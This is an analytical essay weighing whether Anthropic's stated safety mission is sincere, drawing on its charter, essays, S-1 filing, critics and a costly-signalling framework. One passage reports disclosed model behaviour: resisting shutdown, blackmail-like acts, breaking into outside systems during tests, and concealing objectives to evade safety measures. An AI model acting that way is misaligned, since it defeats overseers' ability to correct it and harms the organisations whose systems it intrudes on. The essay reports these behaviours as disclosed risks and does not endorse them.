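# Anthropic's stated safety mission and the dispute over whether it is sincere

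## What Anthropic says it exists to do

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence and sells access to it under the name Claude. Its leaders say they started it because they feared that advanced AI might go badly, and that its products, fundraising and policy work are all meant to help it go well. Outsiders disagree about whether to believe them, and the doubters have different objections. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of playing up threats to win public support for rules that it was well placed to meet. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the rival OpenAI, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These researchers share the company's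 fear of advanced AI but think it is adding to the danger.

The claim in dispute has also shifted over the years, mostly through changes to a few words. The narrowest term is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, without hidden or harmful aims of its own. AI safety is broader and also covers accidents and misuse by criminals or governments. "Benefit to humanity" is broader still and includes curing a disease as well as averting a catastrophe. A company could benefit humanity a great deal while contributing little to alignment, so it matters which of these its founders name as its purpose.

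### The split from OpenAI

Seven OpenAI employees left over safety to start Anthropic, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, who became chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who became president. Nolan dates the founding to 2021, Kahn to 2020. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the founders had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that a model improves by predictable amounts with more computing power and data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model.

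Former employees gave Nolan two reasons for the departure. Several said the main one was that the group did not trust OpenAI's leadership to control such a powerful technology and thought it was not taking safety seriously enough. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. Kahn emphasizes the founders' worry that OpenAI was giving commercial products too much weight relative to safety.

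The difference matters because giving up a good position on principle reveals much more about what people care about than leaving because they can't stand the boss. But the two accounts are hard to separate. Deciding that leaders can't be trusted with a dangerous technology means judging particular people, so a quarrel over safety would also have been a quarrel with Altman. Nolan's informants rank the safety concern first, but they are unnamed and were speaking about five years after the event, which is a reason not to give their ranking much weight.

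Dario Amodei recalled to Kahn in late 2025 that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Investors valued the company at $183 billion at the time. This recollection is convenient for a chief executive in that position, but it may still be true.

### The charter and "Core Views"

The earliest wording of Anthropic's mission is a legal one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose stated in its charter and with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade have the same legal form, so the form alone does not make a company unusual.

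Willison (2026) reproduces the purpose clause from charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the founders pledged to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Every later version up to 2024 replaces that last phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the purpose in almost the same terms. The newer phrase drops the reference to cultural and social improvement and adds one to the long term, which is perhaps closer to how people talk when they worry about human survival.

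Neither version contains the word "safety" or "alignment". Only the adverb "responsibly" reflects the founders' worry, and the corporation promises to promote the development of AI. If the clause is taken literally, a company that stopped building advanced AI because it had become too dangerous might struggle to show that it was still pursuing its purpose. A lawyer could answer that responsible development includes knowing when not to develop. The clause allows both readings, and experts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 describes its legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety, but that is an interpretation of the charter, and only the charter's older, vaguer wording is binding.

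"Core Views" gives a plainer account. In its first years, the company had the motto "show, don't tell" and focused on publishing safety research. By March 2023, enough people had noticed AI's progress that the company thought it was a good time to explain itself.

Anthropic argues that more computing power makes models better across the board, and that the amount going into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. If that continues, AI may equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade or so. But the company says, "We do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well." It compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's. People who build a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position, and if the system's goals conflict with theirs, "the consequences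 could be dire". Anthropic calls this the technical alignment problem. It also describes a second, social source of danger. Rapid progress could upset employment, economies and the balance of power between nations, and a race between companies or countries could push them to deploy untrustworthy systems.

Anthropic says "a major reason" it exists is its belief that someone must do safety research on frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. The company reasons that the worst problems may appear only in such models, and that some remedies work only on them.

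Alignment dominates Anthropic's research programme. The company sorts its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new methods of training systems to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). Anthropic justifies capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks, on the grounds that it supplies the models that alignment researchers study.

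"Core Views" also lays out how hard safety might turn out to be, including a case that would count against the company's whole undertaking. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval. In the middle case, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, humans cannot control a system more capable than themselves, and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The company's job would then be to gather the proof and raise the alarm. The company says it should act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it has sufficient evidence otherwise, because the signs could be sudden and hard to spot.

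Anthropic has published a description of the circumstances in which its main line of work ought to stop, which few companies do. It is unclear whether the company would recognise those circumstances, and it concedes in the document that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The mood inside the company at the time seems to have matched the document. The journalist Kevin Roose, who spent time there in 2023, wrote in a passage that Willison quotes that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations. He compared himself to a food writer who visits a fashionable restaurant and finds that the kitchen staff want to discuss only food poisoning.

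### The upside, the customers and the second essay

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", subtitled "How AI Could Transform the World for the Better", is about AI's potential benefits. It covers biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. Amodei later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had tried to picture a civilization "where the risks had been addressed" and where powerful AI was improving life for everyone. On that description, the essay starts from a world in which humanity has already solved alignment. The essay is consistent with "Core Views", in which the company also expected great benefits if things went well. But it gave the company a second way to present its work publicly, in which the reason to build AI is what AI will do for people.

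By the end of 2025, Anthropic had added a third account of its mission, aimed at customers. "AI safety continues to be the highest-level focus," Dario Amodei told Kahn. He also described "synergies" between safety work and selling to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Daniela Amodei, who runs daily operations and the commercial side, said that she and her brother were "extremely aligned" on values. Kate Jensen, the head of Anthropic's business in the Americas, said a customer's question comes down to whether the model does what the customer asked.

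That description of alignment is fair but incomplete. The company had made the commercial point before the interviews, noting in "Core Views" that alignment techniques are often "economically valuable". But a model can pass a customer's test without passing a safety researcher's, and the founders said they were most afraid of cases where this happens. A model with a hidden aim, for example, could follow every instruction from an insurance company for years. The company itself warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Claude's reliability at work, and the sales that result from it, are therefore weak evidence about the problem in the chess example.

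In January 2026 Amodei returned to the dangers of AI in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of nearly 20,000 words. He presents the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and writes that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", the year Anthropic published "Core Views". The Irish Times (2026) highlighted the line about 2023.

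The central image has since changed. Amodei asks the reader to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027, with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks a competent security official would tell a head of state that this might be the most serious threat in a century. The 2023 image was of a novice playing a chess grandmaster, and the problem was that the designer could not see into the system he had designed. The newer image is of a government facing a new power, and what the geniuses want is one of several questions it raises.

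The long extracts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* give the others a lot of space. Amodei worries most about biology among the ways people could use AI to kill, and he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" with casualties possibly in the millions. He writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and acknowledges that this is "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. He suggests they could use their products to brainwash their users, and says their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". He also describes a trap in which AI is such a glittering prize that civilization will find it very difficult to restrain it at all.

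*The Adolescence of Technology* discusses catastrophe openly but does not despair. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) notes Amodei's distaste for "doomerism", which he thinks peaked in 2023 and 2024. With decisive and careful action, he writes in the essay, "I would even say our odds are good". Read with the line about 2023, his position is that alarm has faded while the danger has grown. The essay still includes alignment among the things that must go right.

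### What the company told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document that a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the founders write that they started the company in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Elsewhere in its filings the company says it strives to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. On the website for the share sale, Anthropic described itself as "dedicated to securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks".

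The letter and the website both put benefits first and do not name specific dangers. Alignment appears in a statement that leading developers "must invest in safety and alignment" to help bring about AI's "responsible diffusion". In 2023 the company built models in order to work on alignment, whereas this statement treats alignment work as an obligation for any company that builds such models, with the goal of spreading the technology responsibly. One sentence from a document of more than 300 pages cannot show that the company's internal priorities have reversed, but it does show what its executives and lawyers thought investors should hear.

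Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, read the whole S-1 filing. His first conclusion, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is that existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, comes up "briefly only in the passive voice", and that the company treats alignment problems mostly as prosaic. He thinks Anthropic is playing down the danger, and wants credit for a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

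He is nearly right about the grammar. In the sentence that caught reporters' attention, the company warns, roughly, that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", above all if they "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" largely on their own. The main clause is active, since the systems pose the risks, but the verbs that follow are passive and have no agent. The sentence doesn't identify who would weaponize the systems or allow them autonomy, although the company is one of the few in a position to allow it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a similar sentence from an amended prospectus from November, in which AI could pose such risks to society "if not developed and deployed responsibly", again with no agent. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include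 human extinction*, the company acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization", which is weaker than "we believe" and attributes the concern to nobody in particular. By contrast, the sentence about dire consequences in the 2023 chess passage begins "If we build an AI system".

Mowshowitz's word "briefly" is harder to judge. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares technology companies' filings and puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, by far the longest; Meta's had 15,600. But most kinds of risk in it are ones that any large company would list, such as losing key staff, depending on a few big customers or running short of computing power, so the section's length does not refute his description. Three of the thirty-five headings in his own commentary mention AI killing everyone, which seems consistent with it.

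His charge that alignment appears as something prosaic is only half fair. The company told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It warned that because Claude writes much of the company's code and does more and more of its safety research, misaligned behaviour could undermine that research or lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". It also disclosed behaviour resembling blackmail, attempts by models to resist shutdown, and four models that broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests, though it found no sign that these models were pursuing goals beyond the task. Mills calls all this "unusually candid", and no ordinary software company has anything like it to report. The charge is fair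 in that the company presents the consequences as ordinary business risks. If AI progresses "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", it says, this could adversely affect Anthropic's business.

Some of this is because securities law requires a company to tell investors what might hurt their investment, and the lawyer drafting the risk section isn't hired to speak for everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to the rest of us, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. This criticism applies to the rules as much as to Anthropic. The founders' letter is a better test because no regulator dictates its tone, and its account of why they started the company goes no further than the word "dangers".

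The chief executive's essays and remarks are much blunter than the mission language in the S-1, and they give a better sense of how worried the leadership is. By Nolan's account, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026, a month before the filing, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

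### The company in late 2026

Anthropic's main product is the Claude family of models. People use them directly, mostly for work, and businesses build them into their own software through a paid interface. Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025, attracted many of those customers, and the company has added versions for particular professions, beginning with finance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the models through their cloud services. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier.

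The company grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, and now has about 5,300. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a record share sale. It ended the first day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan, though by the end of the month that had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Daniela Amodei joked that some people call the company weird, and attributed its difference from other technology companies largely to its "safety-first" culture. Before ringing the opening bell, her brother told the audience that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic's character from the start.

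## What it would mean for the mission to be sincere, and what counts as evidence

Someone in the audience on listing day could have doubted Amodei's remark about an "obsession with safety" in several ways. She might have thought he didn't mean it, or that he meant it but would give way once safety cost the company serious money. She might have expected him to pay whatever it cost but thought he was wrong about what makes AI safer, and that Anthropic was therefore adding to the danger in good faith. Or she might have trusted him on all of this but worried about his successors.

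Those are doubts about four separate claims: that the leaders believe what they say, that the company follows the mission even when doing so means giving something up, that the strategy lowers the risk, and that the company will keep to the mission under later pressure. People on both sides call all of them sincerity, and they often use evidence for one to argue about another.

### How the claims come apart

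Believing in a strategy doesn't make it a good one. The physician Benjamin Rush bled hundreds of patients during Philadelphia's yellow fever epidemic of 1793, and when he fell ill he had his assistants bleed him too. This is very strong evidence that he believed in the treatment, even though it was harmful.

Many of Anthropic's critics make an accusation of this kind. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, announced that it had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement" on the eve of the share sale. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable successors with less and less human direction, "yet races to build it first". Leaders who fully believed their own warnings could still do this. The center also says that the company's conduct doesn't match its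 safety branding. That comes closer to a charge of pretence, but the center calls the conduct "reckless", and reckless people often mean well.

A strategy can also work for someone who doesn't believe in it. An AI executive might think talk of catastrophe is silly but notice that banks pay extra for a model with strong safeguards. He builds the safeguards, his rivals copy them to keep their customers, and everybody is a little safer. The mission can also influence an expensive decision after a company's leader has stopped believing in it. He might decline to override a failed safety test, for example, because his best researchers would resign if he did.

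Whether the mission will last is a separate question. The journalist Emily Chang's documentary *Inside Anthropic* (2026) describes how Google started with the motto "Don't be evil" and quietly retired it as it grew. Founders can mean what they say, make sacrifices for it and choose a good strategy, and still leave behind a company that does none of this. Faithful trustees can also hold a company to a mistaken plan for decades.

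People who disagree about Anthropic's sincerity can easily end up arguing about different questions, as an exchange in October 2026 shows. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, published nine complaints about Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip team and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of acts he called "pro-safety and commercially costly", such as supporting a California AI law and putting strict biological safeguards on Claude. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reproduces both lists, accepts that Amodei's items came at substantial cost, and writes that what someone makes of Anthropic "depends on what parts you care about most". A company could do everything on both lists. Amodei's items suggest that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, while several of Calvin's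 suggest that it is helping to speed up a dangerous technology.

The evidence also arrives at different times. Amodei told CBS News, in reply to the charge of "safety theater", that some things "just can be verified now" while others depend on how the future turns out. Outsiders can already check whether the company turned down a contract, but they can't yet check whether building Claude made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe comes, they may never find out.

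### Safety from what?

The four claims presuppose agreement on what the mission is about, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic has had the wrong idea of safety since its first safety policy. She says the company focuses too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current systems can do, including a chatbot's ordinary errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to create malware, and cybersecurity researchers say someone used it to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf has also accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" once the veneer no longer served the company's interests, to show that it was "open for business".

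A defender can answer the complaint about neglect by saying that a company can put some harms ahead of others and still be sincere. A cancer charity that does nothing about malaria isn't faking its concern for health. Anthropic has also been open about its choice. Firstpost quotes the company describing the Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". The company hasn't ignored everyday faults either, since Amodei told Chang that a good model must not invent facts or help people do harm. Khlaaf could reply that this isn't nearly enough, but then the argument is about how much effort each kind of harm deserves.

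Neglect of present harms is also poor evidence for the "veneer" claim. Someone who really feared that AI might kill everyone would probably let smaller problems wait, so the pattern Khlaaf describes is roughly what one would expect of a true believer. A good reply from her side is that worrying about distant catastrophes costs a company little money, since customers don't ask for refunds over harms that haven't happened, while fixing current errors costs money now.

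The defence is more convincing for the policy document than for the brand, because the company advertises "safety", a word most people would take to include the chatbot's mistakes. A customer who relied on something the chatbot made up could reasonably feel misled, even though the policy made its scope clear to anyone who read it.

### Lies, delusions and changes of mind

If the actions of Anthropic's leaders don't match their words, they may be lying, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Each possibility predicts different future behavior.

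Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has accused Amodei of both dishonesty and delusion. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he wrote in 2025, when he worked for the rival company Meta, that a man who fears AI and keeps building it must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt". Otherwise, he suggested, Amodei has a "huge superiority complex" and believes that only he is enlightened enough to have the technology. LeCun also called him "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". A deluded man believes what he says, so a critic can't consistently accuse him of lying as well. LeCun's claim about power now looks mistaken, since Anthropic has built Mythos, a model that found thousands of security vulnerabilities, including potential flaws in every major operating system.

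A year later LeCun gave a simpler reason for distrust. In Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* (2026) he says that chief executives have "a vested interest" in talking up the power of what they sell. They do, but that interest can lead them either to lie or to believe too easily what is profitable. Private records could help distinguish the two, because a liar tells colleagues something different from what he or she says in public, while a self-deceived leader tells everyone the same thing without closely examining the convenient parts.

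Mixed motives are more common than either, and less damning. Chang asked Amodei whether selling to businesses instead of consumers had been a decision about values or about money. He replied that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will have a hard time: "Either you betray your own values or you become irrelevant." In effect, he said it was both. A surgeon who enjoys being well paid still wants the patient to live, and we start to question the surgeon's motives only when the operation that pays more is wrong for the patient.

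People also change their minds. As a student at the California Institute of Technology, Amodei had a reputation as an anti-war advocate, yet his company was one of the first in AI to work on the US military's classified networks. "Look, the world changes," he told Chang, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the risk to Taiwan. Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, two years before Anthropic started working with the defence contractor Palantir, so he didn't need to invent that reason afterwards, though someone who simply wanted the contract could have given the same one.

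One reversal can't show much about whether the mission is sincere, but a series of them might. Leaders who revise their views because of arguments and events should sometimes make changes that cost the company money. If every change helps revenue, something else probably explains the changes, even if the reason given each time is good.

A company can drift from its stated mission without planning to. Fortune (2025) quotes the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma describes people who hold the values and feel pulled away from them, which is how drift usually works, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. To an outsider who sees only the result,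 drift can look just like a deception planned from the start. The difference matters because better rules and stronger oversight can help people who are drifting, while someone who was never sincere will look for a way round them.

### Why the two kinds of company look alike

Amodei chose a business model in which safety and revenue seldom conflict. This makes him harder to judge, because the public has fewer chances to see which he puts first.

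Amodei's wider strategy makes it harder to judge sincerity from what the company does. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", meaning that Anthropic's safety practices push rivals to adopt similar ones. He wrote to Calvin that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". If he is right, a sincere company has to raise billions, buy enormous amounts of computing power, release excellent models and win large customers. A company that cared only about money would do all of this too, and it would also talk about safety because business customers like to hear about it.

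Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, approaches the same difficulty as a sceptic. In *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (RealClearMarkets, 2026), he asks whether the two have "aligned a bit too neatly" and concludes that the company calls for scrutiny rather than applause. The conclusion is sensible, but the close alignment is weaker evidence than he implies. We would expect it from a cynic who did good only where it was profitable, and also from a sincere founder who had thought hard about incentives and tried to build a company where doing good was profitable as often as possible.

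Each side can explain away almost any evidence against its view. Defenders can say Anthropic signed another huge computing deal because it has to stay at the frontier, and critics can say it gave up revenue to improve its reputation. Amodei concedes that one could suggest ulterior motives for every item on his list.

The useful evidence comes from choices where the two aims conflict, such as turning away a customer who pays well or holding back a product while a competitor ships. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits is the best-known candidate. Such choices are rare, and outsiders often can't tell whether the company really had a choice. Mowshowitz thinks that in several of Amodei's examples, other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic's decision. If so, Anthropic did give something up in those cases, but they are weak evidence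 of what it prefers.

### What makes a signal costly

Scholars of international relations have a similar problem, because a state planning an attack would offer its neighbours the same reassurances as a peaceful one. They therefore look for costly signals. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or fails to keep its word.

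They describe four ways to incur such a cost, a scheme that goes back to the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021):

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, so that breaking it is embarrassing. It costs nothing while the sender keeps the promise.
- Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts from the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities.
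- Installment costs fall due later, as with a system of verification that someone has to keep running.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may earn them back. Investing in models whose workings people can interpret is an example, since those models may also sell.

The CSET paper uses Anthropic's delayed release of the first Claude as an example of installment costs. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising a competitor.

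A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it is harder to bear for a company that doesn't mean what it says. Otherwise, sincere and insincere companies will make it equally often. Mission statements therefore count for little. Rosenstock (2023) writes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that explicit commitments to ethical behaviour "do not and cannot on their own serve as signals of ethical intent", because they become informative only if the companies that make them reliably behave better. Rosenstock also warns that signals requiring large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. A company that thinks it must stay at the frontier to do any good would therefore limit its sacrifices even if it were wholly sincere, leaving the public with less evidence of its sincerity.

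The strength of the evidence also depends on the net cost, which outsiders struggle to estimate. Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos from general release "has hurt us enormously commercially", but in the same answer he said that the model had greatly accelerated research inside Anthropic. Both may be true, but the research benefit offsets some of the commercial loss. Imbrie and colleagues caution in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. A company may attract new customers by taking a costly safety measure, a benefit that a state rarely gets from mobilising its army.

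Even an act that clearly required a large sacrifice is better evidence about the present than about the future. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), discussing how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, gives two reasons. The first, the power shift problem, is that conduct under today's constraints may not predict conduct once AI has made the actor far more powerful, because a patient aggressor would accept the sacrifices needed to look harmless until then. The second, the type shift problem, is that people leave and are replaced, and those who stay can come to want different things.

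Both apply to Anthropic. Turning down some revenue in 2023 is weak evidence about what the company would do with a decisive lead in AI, possibly under other executives. Patell and Guest suggest "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make the feared action very difficult or impossible, so that nobody has to rely on the actor's intentions. A company is in one respect better placed than a state to offer these, because it can give outsiders legal powers over it that a court will enforce.

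### Weighing the evidence, with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much more an act can reveal when it requires a large sacrifice than when it requires a small one. The numbers are invented and are not estimates about Anthropic.

An AI company is sincere, in the sense that concerns choices rather than private belief, if it usually puts safety first even when that means giving something up. An image-driven company wants a reputation for safety because the reputation is useful. Something like the second description could plausibly fit Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

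Now suppose that the chief executive publishes a grave warning about AI. Later a customer offers a contract worth a tenth of the company's revenue, on condition that it remove a safeguard. For each act, divide the probability that a sincere company would do it by the probability that an image-driven one would. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds:

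odds of sincerity after the act = odds before × P(act if sincere) ÷ P(act if image-driven)

| Act (all numbers invented) | If sincere | If image-driven | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the warning | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Refuses the contract | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
| Takes the contract | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 32% |

The warning hardly changes the estimate, because a sincere company and an insincere one would both probably publish it. Refusing the contract changes the estimate a lot. Taking the contract is evidence against sincerity but doesn't disprove it, since in this example even sincere companies take the contract four times out of ten.

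The conclusion also depends on where the reader starts. Amodei told Chang that it is "pretty rational" for someone who knows nothing about him or Anthropic to start from distrust, and that trust "has to be earned in things that we actually do". A reader who accepts this and starts with a 20% probability that the mission is sincere has odds of one to four, which the refusal raises to even odds.

The 0.15, the chance that an image-driven company would refuse, is the number most open to dispute. Such a company, if it took a long view, might expect a famous refusal to bring in nearly as much business as it lost. If it would refuse half the time, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the refusal is almost as weak a piece of evidence as the warning. Much of the argument over whether a particular sacrifice was "just good marketing" is about this figure. The example also assumes that outsiders hear about acceptances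 as often as refusals, but companies tend to announce what they turned down and keep quiet about what they agreed to.

People are most likely to misjudge the evidence when they add up several pieces of it. Suppose the company refuses the contract, defends the refusal in a press statement and then goes to court over it. Neither the statement nor the lawsuit would exist without the refusal. Once it has refused, a sincere company and an image-driven one will both almost certainly defend themselves in public, say with a probability of 0.95, so the statement adds no evidence of sincerity. Whatever the statement said, the sincere company then sues with a probability of 0.90 and the image-driven one with a probability of 0.75, so the lawsuit adds only a little.

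Someone who reads about the refusal, the statement and the lawsuit in three separate articles might rate each as if it were the only evidence. She would multiply ratios of 4, 4 and 4.8 to get about 77, and conclude that the company is 99% likely to be sincere. This counts the refusal three times, because multiplying is valid only if each ratio takes account of what she already knows. Given the refusal, the statement has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and the lawsuit 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. The correct total is 4 × 1 × 1.2 = 4.8, which gives 83%.

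Critics can make the same mistake. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed the MisAnthropic Statement, including Nobel laureates, Turing Award winners and Fields Medal recipients. Most of them are presumably judging the same public record, so their signatures amount to far fewer than a thousand independent findings. Those who understand AI well deserve a hearing on whether the strategy is dangerous, but they are no better informed about whether Amodei believes what he says than anyone else who has read his essays.

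## The argument that a safety-minded company should build advanced AI

Anthropic's founders think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they build it. The explanation they and their colleagues have given over the years has five steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. The most useful safety research needs frontier models.
3. A careful company at the frontier improves its rivals' conduct and public policy.
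4. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of revenue.
5. The good such a company does outweighs the speed it adds to the race.

If all this is true, people who worry about AI should build it, sell it and try to stay among the leaders.

In 2023 Anthropic justified building advanced AI mainly on research grounds. Its broadest short statement of the argument came in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it uses to train Claude's character. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) admit there that the company is in "a peculiar position", since it develops a technology that it believes may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet", not a contradiction. They reason that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. Near the end they describe the strategy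 as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and add that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. They accept that "many good, wise, and reasonable humans disagree" with the strategy.

Calling the strategy a "bet" is candid, but the bet also puts people outside the company at risk. Joe Carlsmith, one of the document's two lead authors, had raised this problem when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to join the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that "no private company should be in a position" to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He took the job anyway, and his reasons are among the most careful published defences of the strategy.

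### Powerful AI is coming anyway

The blogger Philipp Dubach reviewed a dozen of Amodei's interviews in the spring of 2026 and, in *Two Anthropics*, put this claim first in his summary of the company's thesis. The claim's most developed defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He is married to Daniela Amodei and says he is not neutral.

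In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says that too many AI developers want to race, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He therefore rejects the view, held by many people who fear AI, that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer to go slowly but each speeds up for fear of the rest. If Anthropic dropped out, he says, the developers who want to race would be delighted and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the field, he expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would like AI to progress more slowly, but he thinks slowing it by leaving the field would do more harm than good.

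One objection is that the founders call advanced AI inevitable after doing so much to bring it about. Some of the company's former supporters now regard them as moderate accelerationists, who sped up AI while giving safety as the reason. By publishing the scaling laws and training GPT-3, the founding team showed other laboratories what scale could do. On this account, Google's executives were reluctant to invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, though the number of years is a guess.

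Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, made the milder suggestion that if one developer had slowed down between 2019 and 2021, the others might have too, because there were only two or three serious developers then and their leaders were all fairly anxious about the technology. Karnofsky agreed that the effect would have been larger then, but still thought it would have been moderate, because other people were close to noticing the same things and he doubted that anyone would have done much with the extra time.

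The argument is much more convincing now than it was in 2021, when the founders acted on it. The field now includes well-funded companies in the United States, China and Europe, and Anthropic's departure wouldn't stop them. Anyone deciding what Anthropic should do next has to start from the field as it is today.

Every new company can also use the same argument. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI, so each company's existence helped justify the next. Carlsmith replies that staying out on principle makes sense if your choice is linked to other people's, so that they stay out as well, but that some developers openly say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. He also sees a clear solution in principle, an enforced agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely,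 and he wants Anthropic to be ready to support one. If the company made such an agreement less likely, it would help keep the first premise of its own argument true.

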